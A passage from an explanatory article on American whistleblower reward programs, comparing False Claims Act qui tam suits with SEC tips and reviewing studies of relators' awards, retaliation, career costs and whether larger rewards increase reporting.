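# Do Financial Rewards Increase Whistleblowing? Evidence from the SEC and False Claims Act Programs, and What It Implies for AI Developers

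## How the two reward programs work

A whistleblower award is money a government pays someone whose information leads to a successful enforcement action. Two American programs pay such awards on a large scale. Under the False Claims Act, an 1863 law against defrauding the federal government, a private person can sue the wrongdoer on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, pays people who report violations of securities law a percentage of the money it collects as a result. Outsiders can use both programs; for example, a trader who has analyzed a company's accounts may qualify. But the programs are meant mainly to attract insiders, meaning current or former employees, executives and contractors who learned of the conduct through their work.

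Fraud is hard to see from outside a company, and the people who can see it usually risk their jobs by reporting it. An award offers some compensation for that risk. Whether awards bring more and better reports, and whether they also bring frivolous or late ones, is an empirical question. The same question now arises about companies that develop advanced AI, whose employees may hold stock worth far more than a typical award. The answer depends largely on who can claim an award, how much they can receive, and who decides, and the two programs differ on these points.

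### A suit on the government's behalf

Lawyers call a private suit under the False Claims Act a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase for a person who sues for the king as well as for himself. They call the person who files it the relator. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013) traces such suits to antiquity and notes that they were once common, but that federal law now allows them only under the False Claims Act and some statutes protecting Indians. The Act applies to anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for payment to the government or causes someone else to do so. For example, a clinic might bill Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, for treatment it never gave.

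The relator starts by filing a complaint under seal, which means the court keeps it off the public record and the defendant does not receive a copy. Only the government receives the complaint, along with a written account of the relator's evidence. The Justice Department investigates while the complaint is sealed. The seal lasts 60 days, and courts can extend it for good cause (*United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, Judge Willett, Fifth Circuit federal appeals court, 2026).

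The government then decides whether to intervene, meaning take over the suit. If it does, it takes primary responsibility for the case and the relator has a secondary role. If it declines, the relator has the right to continue alone, in the government's name but at the relator's own expense. The case then proceeds like other civil litigation, towards a dismissal, a settlement or a trial.

A defendant who loses owes treble damages, three times what the government lost, plus a civil penalty for each false claim. The penalty rises with inflation. For penalties that courts assess after July 3, 2025, it runs from $14,308 to $28,619 per claim, according to Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties*. When a company sends many small bills, the penalties can far exceed the damages. A thousand false invoices for $100 each cost the government $100,000,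 so the treble damages are $300,000, but the minimum penalties total more than $14 million.

If the government intervenes, the relator receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds, depending on the extent to which the relator "substantially contributed to the prosecution of the action" (OpenJurist, *31 USC 3730*). If the relator litigates alone, the range is 25% to 30% (PolicyRisk). The higher range makes sense as payment for the extra work and risk, since a relator whose suit fails has spent years and a lot of lawyers' time for nothing. A court can award no more than 10% if the suit rests mainly on information from public hearings, government reports or the news media that came from someone other than the relator. It can also reduce the share of a relator who planned and initiated the fraud, and a relator convicted for a part in it receives nothing.

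Relators can win large verdicts without the government's help. In *Penelow v. Janssen*, two relators accused a unit of Johnson & Johnson of tactics that caused federal health programs to pay improper claims. The government declined to intervene, and the relators took the case to trial and won a $1.64 billion verdict, according to the National Law Review's *The Third Circuit Joins the FCA Constitutionality Debate* (2026). If that sum stood and the company paid it in full, the relators' statutory share would be between $410 million and $492 million. They sued in 2012, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award*, and the company's appeal was still pending in 2026.

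The government can still end a suit that a relator pursues alone. The Justice Department can intervene late if it shows good cause, and can then dismiss the suit over the relator's objection, provided that the relator has notice and a chance at a hearing. It did this in a suit brought by Brook Jackson, who worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a contractor that ran three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Jackson reported concerns about trial conduct to supervisors and then to the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired Jackson the same day. Jackson filed the qui tam suit in January 2021 and continued it alone after the government declined to intervene. The government later intervened to have the case dismissed, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden several agencies with requests for evidence. In November 2026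 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal. Willett said that the government controls the claims even when a relator brings the suit.

### What Congress changed in 1986

The program has had this form since 1986. The original 1863 Act gave a successful relator half the recovery. In 1943 Congress capped the share at 10% if the government took over the case and 25% if it did not, with no minimum. Few people sued under these terms, which also barred any suit based on information the government already had, even if the relator had supplied it.

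By the 1980s, fraud in military procurement had become a political problem. A committee report on the reform bill (U.S. Senate, 1986) cited 2,311 Defense Department fraud investigations in 1984, up 30% from 1982, and argued that only "a coordinated effort of both the Government and the citizenry" would reduce the losses. Congress had already set treble damages for false claims on Defense Department contracts in November 1985, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Civil actions for false claims*. The 1986 amendments to the Act made treble damages the general rule, up from double, and raised the penalty for each claim from $2,000 to between $5,000 and $10,000.

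They also set the present shares. For a relator who litigates alone, the maximum rose only from 25% to 30%, but the minimum rose from zero to 25% in the ordinary case. For a relator in a case that the government takes over, the new minimum was 15%, which was more than the old maximum for such cases.

Other changes made cases easier to win. Congress defined "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so plaintiffs no longer had to prove specific intent to defraud. It set the burden of proof at a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). Relators gained the right to remain a party after the government intervened, and employees gained a legal remedy against employers who punish them for helping with a case. Because Congress passed these changes together with the larger shares, nobody can attribute a later rise in suits to the larger shares alone.

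### Who is too late to sue

Two restrictions keep relators from collecting on information the government already has. Under the first-to-file bar, once one relator has filed, no other private person can bring a related suit on the same underlying facts while the first is pending. If two engineers at the same contractor know of the same fraud, the second to file gets nothing from their own suit, even with better evidence. This gives insiders a reason to file quickly, especially if they suspect that colleagues know too. Because the first complaint is under seal, the second engineer may have no way to find out that it exists.

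The public disclosure bar replaced the old rule on information in the government's possession. A court must dismiss a qui tam suit if substantially the same allegations have already come out in a federal hearing or proceeding, a federal report, audit or investigation, or the news media, unless the government opposes the dismissal or the relator is an original source. Relators qualify as original sources if they told the government before the public disclosure, or if they have independent knowledge that materially adds to what is public and gave it to the government before filing suit. People who assemble a case from newspaper articles usually fail the second test, which an insider with internal documents can often meet.

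### A tip to the SEC

A whistleblower in the SEC program submits a tip to the agency on a standard form and does not file a lawsuit. A person who wants to stay anonymous can submit the tip through a lawyer. SEC staff read it and decide whether to open an investigation, add the information to an existing one, or do nothing. The whistleblower has no say in the decision and no right to progress reports.

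If the SEC brings a case and wins or settles it, the tipster can receive an award only if the monetary sanctions exceed $1 million. An enforcement action that meets this threshold is called a covered action, and several judgments or orders in the same action can count together towards it. The SEC's Office of the Whistleblower posts a notice of each covered action, and the tipster has 90 days from the notice to apply for an award. Staff send the claimant a preliminary determination, which the claimant can contest before the Commission issues a final order. Claimants can appeal a denial to a federal court, but they cannot appeal the amount of an award within the permitted range, because Congress left that decision to the Commission.

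To qualify, a person must voluntarily provide original information that leads to the successful action. Each part of this requirement has a technical meaning, and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes how claims fail to meet it. Information is not voluntary if the claimant provides it only after the SEC or certain other authorities have made a request, inquiry or demand on the same subject.

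Original information has to come from the claimant's independent knowledge or independent analysis. Because analysis counts, an outside researcher who works only from published accounts can qualify if the work reveals something that is not apparent from the accounts themselves. The rules are stricter for some insiders, excluding much of what lawyers, outside auditors and compliance staff learn in those roles. There are exceptions, such as when the person reasonably believes that disclosure is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to investors.

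The information must also have contributed to the case, so the SEC denies claims when its enforcement staff never received the tip or did not use it. It also denies claims when the claimant never submitted the information to the SEC as Dodd-Frank requires. An insider who goes only to a journalist may therefore have no claim to an award, even if a large fine follows.

Successful claimants in an action together receive between 10% and 30% of the sanctions collected, so if three people qualify, they share one award. The money comes from a dedicated Investor Protection Fund, which the SEC fills from sanctions that violators pay. The percentage applies to what the agency collects, not what it orders. In September 2025, the Commission granted an award to a whistleblower who had helped staff understand complicated transactions, identify key witnesses and prepare subpoenas, but it made no payment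 because it had not collected any money from the defendants by then.

Where in the range an award falls depends on seven factors in the agency's rules. Four can raise it:

- the significance of the information, which the SEC treats as a critical driver of the percentage
- the help that the whistleblower gives during the investigation or the litigation
- the law enforcement interest, which may be high where a fraud is still harming investors or where part of it took place abroad
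- use of the employer's own compliance or reporting system, which the rules reward but do not require

The other three factors can lower the award: unreasonable delay in reporting, culpability in the misconduct, and interference with the employer's internal reporting system. A culpable whistleblower can still receive an award. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC reduced four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or gained financially from it. This seems sensible for a program meant to attract insiders, since the person who knows most about a fraud has often taken some part in it.

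In smaller cases, the SEC mostly uses a default instead of this weighing. Since December 2020, it has presumed that a claimant should receive the full 30% if it does not reasonably expect the maximum award to exceed $5 million and none of the three negative factors is present. It can still award less, for instance if the whistleblower gave only limited assistance. In larger cases, where the presumption does not apply, the SEC may not reduce the percentage merely because the award would be large.

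### The same $20 million in both programs

Suppose an insider at a government contractor reveals overbilling that cost the government $6 million. A court triples that to $18 million and adds penalties of $20,000 for each of 100 false invoices, or $2 million, so the recovery is $20 million. Suppose also that an insider at a listed company tips off the SEC about false statements to investors, and the agency collects $20 million in sanctions. The possible awards, before tax and lawyers' fees, are as follows.

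| Route | Share | Award on $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qui tam suit, government intervenes | 15–25% | $3 million to $5 million |
| Qui tam suit, relator litigates alone | 25–30% | $5 million to $6 million |
| SEC tip | 10–30% | $2 million to $6 million |

The minimum awards differ more than the maximums, and an SEC tipster in a $20 million case faces the widest range of possible awards. The 30% presumption does not apply because the maximum award of $6 million exceeds the $5 million limit. That limit corresponds to collections of about $16.7 million, and a case just above it can bring a smaller award than a case just below it. On $16 million, a tipster with no negative factors can presume an award of $4.8 million. On $20 million, the same tipster might receive 20%, or $4 million.

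Whether the presumption applies also depends on how much the SEC expects to collect. If the SEC ordered $20 million but expected to collect only $8 million, the maximum award would be $2.4 million, and the presumption would apply again. For a recovery of $900,000, a relator would receive between $135,000 and $270,000, depending on the share, while an SEC tipster would receive nothing because the amount is below the SEC program's threshold.

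These figures all assume that somebody brings a case, and the programs differ in who can do so. A relator whom the Justice Department turns down can still go to court, gather evidence from the defendant and put the matter before a jury. Nobody can sue a company in the SEC's name, and a tipster cannot compel the agency to investigate, bring charges or seek more than $1 million. A tipster whom the staff ignore can only wait, though waiting avoids the expense of litigation. An SEC award therefore depends on the agency's interest from beginning to end. A relator can win a qui tam award without the government's support but, as Jackson's case shows, not over its active opposition.

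### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

The relator's independence has also led to constitutional challenges to qui tam suits. Article II of the Constitution gives the President the executive power and the duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and it sets out how officers of the United States are appointed. A relator enforces federal law in court without being appointed and, at least when the government declines to intervene, without day-to-day direction from the executive branch. In 2023, three Supreme Court justices suggested in *Polansky*, a case on the government's power to dismiss qui tam suits, that this arrangement might be unconstitutional.

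Clarissa Zafirov, a physician in Florida, filed a routine qui tam suit alleging that an employer and related companies gave Medicare false diagnosis codes to obtain higher payments. The government declined to intervene, and Zafirov pursued the case alone. In 2024 a federal district court in Florida dismissed it at the defendants' request, holding that a relator is an officer and that Zafirov had not been properly appointed as one.

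On September 1, 2026 the Eleventh Circuit vacated that ruling. Its three judges agreed that relators are not officers, because they hold no continuing position. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) lists the court's grounds. A relator's role ends with the particular case, and the duties never extend beyond it, however many years it takes. The pay is a single share that depends on success, not a recurring salary from public funds. The role is also personal, in that a second relator cannot take over the case from the first. The court used this last point to distinguish relators from the independent counsel, a temporary prosecutor whom the Supreme Court had treated as an officer in *Morrison v. Olson* and whose investigation a successor could take over. The Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had already rejected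 the same challenge, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

The court decided only the question about appointments. It sent the case back for the district court to consider the other two arguments, that relators wield executive power which belongs to the President and that the President has too little control over them to ensure faithful execution of the laws. The Justice Department's power to dismiss a suit, even late and over the relator's objection, seems a fairly good answer to the argument about control, though the department has to choose to use it.

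The issue is also before other courts. The Third Circuit heard argument in the Janssen case in March 2026, then referred it to a mediator without deciding it. An appeal raising the question is pending in the Fifth Circuit, where two judges have urged their colleagues to reconsider the precedent in favor of qui tam suits. Morgan Lewis expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court soon. The Justice Department continues to defend the law, and relators can still file suits. If the challengers won, the government could still bring False Claims Act cases, but insiders would lose the right to bring them without the government. The challenge would largely not apply to the SEC program, because tipsters don't exercise government power.

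## What an insider stands to gain and lose

An insider who has just found false invoices has to decide whether to report them without knowing whether the government will recover anything, and usually while still drawing a salary from the company that sent them. If the government does recover money, say $20 million, the insider's share as relator is easy to work out, but that happens years after the decision.

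If only money mattered, the decision would come down to an inequality. Reporting pays if

p × s × R × d > C

The first term, p, is the chance that the case ends in a payment and that this insider qualifies for a share, for example by filing before any colleague does. The award share, s, is between 10% and 30% for most successful claimants in the two programs. The recovery, R, is the sum the government collects from the wrongdoer. The product of these three terms is the expected award. It is an average over many insiders in the same position, so it can be large even when most of them receive nothing.

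The discount for waiting, d, is a number between 0 and 1. For an insider who values $100 today the same as $105 in a year, a discount rate of 5%, d is about 0.82 for a four-year wait. At a rate of 10%, d is 0.68. Someone who has lost a job and is borrowing to pay the mortgage would reasonably use an even higher rate.

C is the personal cost of reporting, including lost pay, a slower career, legal expenses, time, strain and any company stock the employee forfeits by leaving. Much of this cost is fairly likely and comes long before any award, which is unlikely. A cautious person would therefore want the left side to exceed C by a good margin before reporting.

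The inequality leaves out motives unrelated to the award. A nurse who cannot bear to see her clinic bill for treatment it never gave may report it without any award. An accountant who signed false statements may report them for fear of being blamed later, and a manager passed over for promotion may want revenge. Loyalty to colleagues, on the other hand, discourages reporting. The inequality therefore shows only whether money alone would be enough reason to report, and many people will act contrary to its result.

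### The average qui tam suit

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides evidence on most of these terms from 5,138 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012. It estimates what a relator could expect to receive from the share of suits that settled (p = 18.5%), the average settlement (R = $3.8 million) and the average fraction that relators collected (s = 20%). Multiplying these gives about $140,000, or nearly three years' pay for the median employee of a listed company.

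Relators who received an award waited an average of four years after filing, and three quarters were paid within five years. An award of $140,000 paid after four years is worth about $115,000 when the relator files, at a discount rate of 5%, or $96,000 at 10%. Lawyers' fees and taxes reduce its value further.

The estimate of $140,000 may be much too low, however. Settlements in all 5,138 suits totaled $18.3 billion, or about $3.6 million per suit filed, including those that never settled. Among the suits with available court papers, those that settled averaged $19 million. The $3.8 million average settlement behind the estimate is so close to $3.6 million that it probably includes failed suits as zeros. If so, multiplying it by 18.5% counts the risk of failure twice. Taking 20% of $3.6 million instead gives an expected award of about $710,000 per suit, or roughly $540,000 per relator, because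 some suits have more than one.

Neither figure describes the usual outcome. Fewer than 30% of the suits with court papers settled, so most relators in that group collected nothing, and a few very large settlements account for much of the average. Suits filed in 2003 alone produced 23% of all the money. The true value of p is also uncertain, because the data omit about 2,500 suits from the period that were still under seal, and many of the later suits may not have had time to settle.

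James Hicks, a PeopleSoft employee, was one of the relators who won. He warned the company's national sales manager that PeopleSoft was hiding discounts from the government and so overcharging it for software. The manager told him to do nothing. PeopleSoft fired Hicks in January 2000, and he sued in March 2003. The Justice Department intervened three years later, and the company settled for $98.5 million in October 2006, almost seven years after firing him. The statutory range for such a case, 15% to 25%, would put his award between $14.8 million and $24.6 million.

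Hicks had already lost the job before suing, so that loss was no longer a reason not to sue. For an insider in this position, C includes only the further harm the suit might do, and a fairly small expected award can exceed it. For an employee who still has a job and has told nobody, C includes all the harm that might follow from reporting, including the loss of the job.

### Jobs and income after reporting

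To measure retaliation, Dey and colleagues read the complaints of 897 employees who had reported the problem internally before suing. According to these employees, the company ignored the report in 60% of cases, tried to cover up the problem in 10%, and investigated internally in 6%. It fired the employee in 37% of cases. Employees also described harassment (16%), threats (10%), demotion (6%) and suspension (2.5%), and 7% quit. About a fifth reported no retaliation.

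These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and a relator who is also seeking compensation for retaliation has a reason to emphasize it. The sample also leaves out people whose employers listened and fixed the problem, since they had no reason to sue. The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk of raising a concern with a manager, though a better one to what happens when the company refuses to act and the dispute ends up in court.

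The later careers of these relators look less bleak, based on the professional networking profiles of 89 who had worked at listed companies. The average gap before the next job was 1.1 years. The next job was better than the old one for 31% and equivalent for 21%, while 10% took a worse job and 21% became self-employed. The other profiles did not contain enough information to tell. More than a third changed industry. For 58%, the latest job, which started eight years after filing on average, was at least as good as the one they had lost. These figures are probably somewhat too favorable, because people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a public profile.

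A comparison with coworkers gives better evidence on income. The study matched 86 of the 89 with someone who had worked at the same company at the same time in a similar position, and who was of similar age and preferably the same gender. It then used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in income between the two groups. For example, if a whistleblower's income rose by 2% after the suit while the coworker's rose by 10%, the estimated effect of whistleblowing is a loss of eight percentage points. This removes the effects of a recession or a bad year at the company, which would affect both people.

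The researchers had no data on individual pay, so they used address records to find the census tract where each person lived and took its median income as a proxy for their income. A census tract is a small area whose boundaries the Census Bureau draws around fairly similar households. By this measure, whistleblowers' income fell by 7.3% to 8.6% relative to their coworkers', and the gap remained ten years after filing. The larger figure is about $6,500 a year.

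The proxy can understate or overstate the loss. A whistleblower who takes a large pay cut but keeps the same house shows almost no loss, while one who moves to a cheaper town for an equally good job shows a loss that did not occur. Understatement seems more likely, since people often stay in their homes for a while after a drop in pay, so the true loss is probably larger than the estimate. The coworkers may also have differed from the whistleblowers in temperament or known nothing about the fraud.

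Other public records show that whistleblowers were more likely than their coworkers to face court judgments and liens (creditors' claims on their property), mostly in the first year. They were no more likely to go bankrupt, divorce or acquire a criminal record. The data did not include medical records, so these results do not cover depression or anxiety.

These findings allow a rough estimate of C for an ordinary employee. Losing $6,500 a year for ten years costs about $50,000 at a 5% discount rate. Going 1.1 years without the median salary of $50,600 adds about $56,000. The total of $106,000 is slightly less than the authors' expected award, which is worth $115,000 at the same discount rate, but lawyers' fees and taxes would exceed the difference. With an expected award of $540,000, the average relator comes out well ahead. The authors conclude that awards seem to compensate whistleblowers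 for their financial losses. This looks right on average, particularly if their estimate of the award is too low, but most relators bear the costs and never receive an award.

### A harsher picture from the largest frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), an earlier study of large companies, is more pessimistic. It examined 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was public, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities. Many told reporters they would not do it again.

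The 82% figure rests on only 17 people, according to Dey and colleagues, so it represents about 14 cases, and two or three different outcomes would change it a lot. The two studies also count different things. The closest equivalent in the larger study is the total for firings, resignations, demotions and suspensions, which is at most 53%. Including harassment and threats, about 80% of employees in that study suffered some form of retaliation. Both studies suggest that retaliation is normal in cases that get this far. They differ more on how often people lose their jobs, and here the study with 897 employees deserves more weight.

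Publicity may explain part of the difference. The frauds in the smaller study were among the biggest of the period, including those at Enron and WorldCom. An employee named in national news coverage of such a case would probably find it harder to get another job than one who sues a local clinic. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower was not individually identified, which Dyck and colleagues attribute to fear of the penalties for bringing bad news. Anonymity is therefore one way to reduce C, and the SEC program offers it to tipsters who use a lawyer.

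The rewards in these cases were also far larger, averaging $46.7 million for successful qui tam relators in the sample. That average covers only people who had already won, in some of the largest frauds in the country, so it doesn't show what an insider could expect when deciding whether to sue. The paper also reports that, for many employees, avoiding legal liability for their own part in a fraud mattered more than money.

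### Why executives seldom sue

Executives often know the most about a fraud, but few become relators. In the suits for which Dey and colleagues had court papers, upper management accounted for 4% of employee relators, compared with 59% for rank-and-file staff and 27% for middle managers. Companies have fewer executives than other employees, so the low share does not by itself show that executives are reluctant. But Dey and colleagues say the expected award may not be large enough to motivate upper management, and the inequality makes this plausible.

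For an executive who earns $500,000 a year, the paper's expected award of $140,000 is less than four months' pay. A third of executives' suits settled, for $23 million on average, compared with a quarter of rank-and-file suits, for about $17 million. At a 20% share, the expected award is about $1.5 million for an executive's suit and $840,000 for a rank-and-file employee's, before any division among several relators. That is three years' pay for the executive and more than 16 years' pay for an employee who earns $50,600. The executive may also lose stock, which can be worth more than the salary.

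It is unclear how executives fare after blowing the whistle. Of the six whose careers could be traced, none went straight to a job as good as the old one, two took a worse job and three became self-employed. Yet the neighborhood measure showed no loss of income for upper management, and even a gain after five years. Both results are weak evidence because they cover so few people.

### Unpredictable payments at the SEC

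An insider considering a report to the SEC has less information. The agency publishes totals for each fiscal year, which ends on September 30, and they have varied widely. The figures for 2024 come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and those for 2025 come from the next year's report. The agency issued its 2026 report on November 16, 2026, and *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) gives the main numbers.

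| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Individual awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The number of awards barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but the average fell by more than three quarters. A few very large awards can cause swings like this. In April 2026, the agency awarded more than $50 million to one person who had provided significant information early in an investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). That was nearly a third of the year's total, and without it the average award for 2026 would have been about $1.7 million. Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency is still being stingier with awards, despite the higher total.

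In fiscal 2025, the SEC denied awards to 275 people in final orders, and only about 15% of those who got a final decision that year won an award. This percentage is a poor estimate of p for an insider with strong evidence. The rejected claimants include people whose tips the staff never used, which pushes the percentage down. It also leaves out everyone who had no award to claim because their tip never led to a covered action, and this pushes it up.

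The timing of decisions is also hard to predict. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). By early August, it had awarded $88 million to 25 people (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). If the count of 25 is comparable with the annual total, about 40 of the year's 65 awards came in its last two months.

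Even a successful claimant may have to wait for the money. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid whistleblowers about $170 million, almost three times what it awarded that year, and the total it still owed on awards fell by about $105 million, so much of the money went to people who had won their awards in earlier years. An insider estimating d has to allow for the investigation, the lawsuit or settlement, the award claim and the payment.

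The recovery depends on how aggressively the agency enforces the law, and when sanctions fall, possible awards fall in proportion. For fiscal 2025, the SEC reported about $1.4 billion in disgorgement (the return of illegal profits) with interest and $1.3 billion in civil penalties, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). These sums exclude some unusual items, such as judgments in a long-running case over an $8 billion Ponzi scheme. In fiscal 2026, monetary relief was only about $1.1 billion, from 348 enforcement actions (WilmerHale, *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*, 2026), 22% fewer actions than the year before (Law360, *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*).

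The maximum awards would have totaled $810 million if all $2.7 billion had come from whistleblowers' cases and the SEC had collected all of it. The maximum on $1.1 billion would be $330 million. Smaller sanctions can also push a case below the $1 million threshold for an award.

Awards rose in 2026 even though sanctions fell, probably because the SEC decides award claims well after the enforcement action, so the 2026 awards mostly reflect sanctions from earlier years. If so, the low sanctions of 2026 will reduce awards later in the decade. WilmerHale reports that the agency's enforcement leaders want staff to do more but do not measure success by case counts or dollar amounts. That may be sensible for an enforcement division, but a case that stops a fraud with a small penalty is worth little to an insider hoping for a percentage.

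### What relators say moved them

Whistleblowers who have been through the process describe motives quite different from those in the inequality. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports interviews with 26 of the 42 relators identified in 17 qui tam cases that drug manufacturers settled between 2001 and 2009. The companies had allegedly inflated prices, paid kickbacks to doctors or marketed drugs for unapproved uses. Of the 26 interviewed, 22 were insiders.

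All 26 said the prospect of an award had not motivated them to take part in the lawsuit. Eleven cited personal integrity, seven cited protecting patients or the public, and seven cited bringing wrongdoers to justice. Five feared being blamed if someone else discovered the fraud. Some gave more than one reason. Only six had set out to file a qui tam suit. The others came to it after consulting a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or after family or friends encouraged them to sue. Of the 22 insiders, 18 had first tried to fix the problem within the company.

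The cases took 4.9 years on average and demanded a great deal of work. One relator estimated spending thousands of hours. More than half of the relators took an active part in the investigation, for example by wearing a hidden recorder to meetings or copying documents. Ten described conflict with the government's investigators, and some complained that officials told them nothing about the case's progress, even when a settlement was close.

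Eighteen of the 22 insiders said the company pressured them after they complained, and at least eight described devastating financial consequences. One lost two houses, had cars repossessed and used up a retirement account. Thirteen relators reported stress-related health problems, and six reported divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict. Only two insiders still worked in the pharmaceutical industry after the settlement. The four outsiders reported no similar problems and none changed jobs, which suggests that most of C comes from working for the accused company.

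After lawyers' fees and taxes, the relators received between $100,000 and $42 million, with a median of $3 million. Most still considered the money small relative to the time they spent and the damage to their careers, and the prevailing view was that it had not made up for what they went through. One said that staying and taking stock options would have paid more. Still, 22 of the 26 felt that their actions were important for ethical, psychological or spiritual reasons. Conscience evidently mattered a lot to this group, so an inequality that includes only money would have predicted their decisions badly.

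The relators' denials about money may not be entirely reliable, because they were looking back years later, after receiving large sums, and few people like to say that they reported a crime for the payment. An award can also matter without being the relator's motive. A lawyer who expects a share of it may take a case that the client could not afford to bring, and may be the one who suggests a qui tam suit.

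The sample also includes only relators who received money, from cases that settled for between $10 million and $1.4 billion, so Kesselheim and colleagues could not observe p. A relator whose suit failed might have had the same five years of strain without receiving $3 million, and might remember the decision differently. The sample excludes employees who saw the same conduct and kept quiet. Some relators said that most of their colleagues would not risk their jobs, for personal or family reasons. A larger award would have to persuade those colleagues, but interviews with relators cannot show what would persuade them.

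## Whether larger rewards bring more and better reports

Three studies of American fraud cases suggest that larger awards bring more reports, though probably not many more, and there is little sign that the extra reports are worse than the rest. To test whether money would persuade employees who now keep quiet, the studies compare industries, courts and states, and try to isolate differences in the potential award from other differences. Each study has weaknesses that could account for much of what it found.

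### Health care and other industries

The False Claims Act pays only for exposing frauds against the government. An employee of a hospital chain that bills Medicare can therefore earn an award, while an employee of a clothing retailer usually could not before the SEC program existed. Dyck and colleagues used this difference to test whether financial rewards affect whistleblowing. Of their 216 frauds, they studied the 152 exposed by someone other than the company's management or board. They read about 800 news articles per case to find who first set the exposure in motion. At Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the Enron whistleblower.

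Employees exposed 7 of the 17 frauds in health care (41%) and 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%). If employees in the two groups were equally likely to come forward, a gap this large would appear by chance in about 1 of every 200 samples.

The paper also checked three explanations other than money. One is that awards tempt employees to make baseless accusations, so health care has more of them. The paper had drawn its frauds from 501 shareholder lawsuits, after screening out as frivolous those that courts dismissed, those that settled for less than $3 million, and a few other types. To test the explanation, it compared how often this screen removed health-care suits and other suits. By the paper's counts, the screen removed 13 of 30 health-care suits (43%) and 272 of 471 others (58%). The paper prints 37% for health care, which does not match its counts, but either figure is lower than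 the 58% for other suits.

This check deserves little weight. With only 30 health-care suits, the difference could easily be due to chance. Shareholders' lawyers also tend to file such suits when a company's share price falls, so the quality of the suits is poor evidence about the quality of employees' reports.

Another possibility is that employees speak up more in closely regulated industries, where misconduct may endanger the public. The study tested this by adding a category for regulated companies, including banks, utilities, transportation firms and health care companies. Employees in this wider group were no more likely than others to expose a fraud, and the gap for health care remained about 30 percentage points.

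The third possibility is that health-care companies have fewer layers of management, so ordinary employees see more of what executives do. Employees did expose more frauds in industries with flatter hierarchies, but the health-care gap was still 31 points after allowing for this, and 37 after allowing for both hierarchy and regulation.

These last two checks are more convincing, but they rest on the same seven cases. If two of the seven had been credited to someone else, the health-care share would have been 29%, and the gap would no longer have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The result also depends on a few people. All the qui tam relators in the paper's list of employee whistleblowers worked in health care, at Columbia/HCA, Olsten, Quorum and Apria, and the same executive was the relator in both the Columbia/HCA and Olsten cases.

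Other employees who exposed frauds at health-care companies seem to have had different motives. The paper suggests that a vice president at HealthSouth wanted to limit his legal liability, and that doctors employed by PhyCor wanted better working conditions. Neither case involved a qui tam suit, so awards may not explain all of the difference between 14% and 41%.

Dyck and colleagues mention defense as another field where qui tam suits matter, but they do not test it separately. If employees had also exposed an unusually large share of frauds at defense contractors, the result would be harder to attribute to something peculiar to medicine, such as a nurse's or doctor's sense of duty to patients.

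The comparison also measures the share of exposed frauds that employees bring to light, not the total number exposed. Suppose 20 frauds surface in an industry and employees expose four of them. If awards lead employees to expose four more that journalists would have found a month later, the employees' share doubles to 40%, but the total is still 20. If those four would otherwise have stayed hidden, the total rises to 24 and the employees' share rises to only 33%. The share rises less in the second case, even though the public benefits much more.

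### Three court rulings that raised payouts

Dey and colleagues compared courts, which avoided the problem of comparing different industries. The 94 federal district courts, where relators file their suits, belong to 12 regional circuits, each with an appeals court whose rulings bind the district courts below it. A ruling that makes qui tam suits more lucrative therefore affects relators in that circuit but not elsewhere. Three randomly selected judges usually decide an appeal, so the timing and direction of such a ruling should have little to do with how much fraud local employees are seeing.

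The study uses three rulings:

- In *Killingsworth v. Northrop* (1994), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that the Justice Department could influence a settlement between a relator and a defendant only if it had intervened in the case. In other circuits it could veto settlements even in cases it had declined. The ruling let a defendant offer the relator more money in exchange for a broad release from related claims. It also gave the department a reason to intervene more often, to stop relators from giving away the government's claims, and intervention makes a settlement much more likely.
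- In *United States v. Larry Reed & Sons* (2002), the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, held that damages could exceed the amount alleged in the original complaint. A relator who discovered more fraud during the case could therefore receive a share of a larger recovery.
- In *Tyson v. Amerigroup* (2007), a case from Illinois in the Seventh Circuit, a jury verdict led to penalties that the defendant challenged as excessive. The plaintiffs prevailed, which made it clearer that penalties could greatly exceed the damages.

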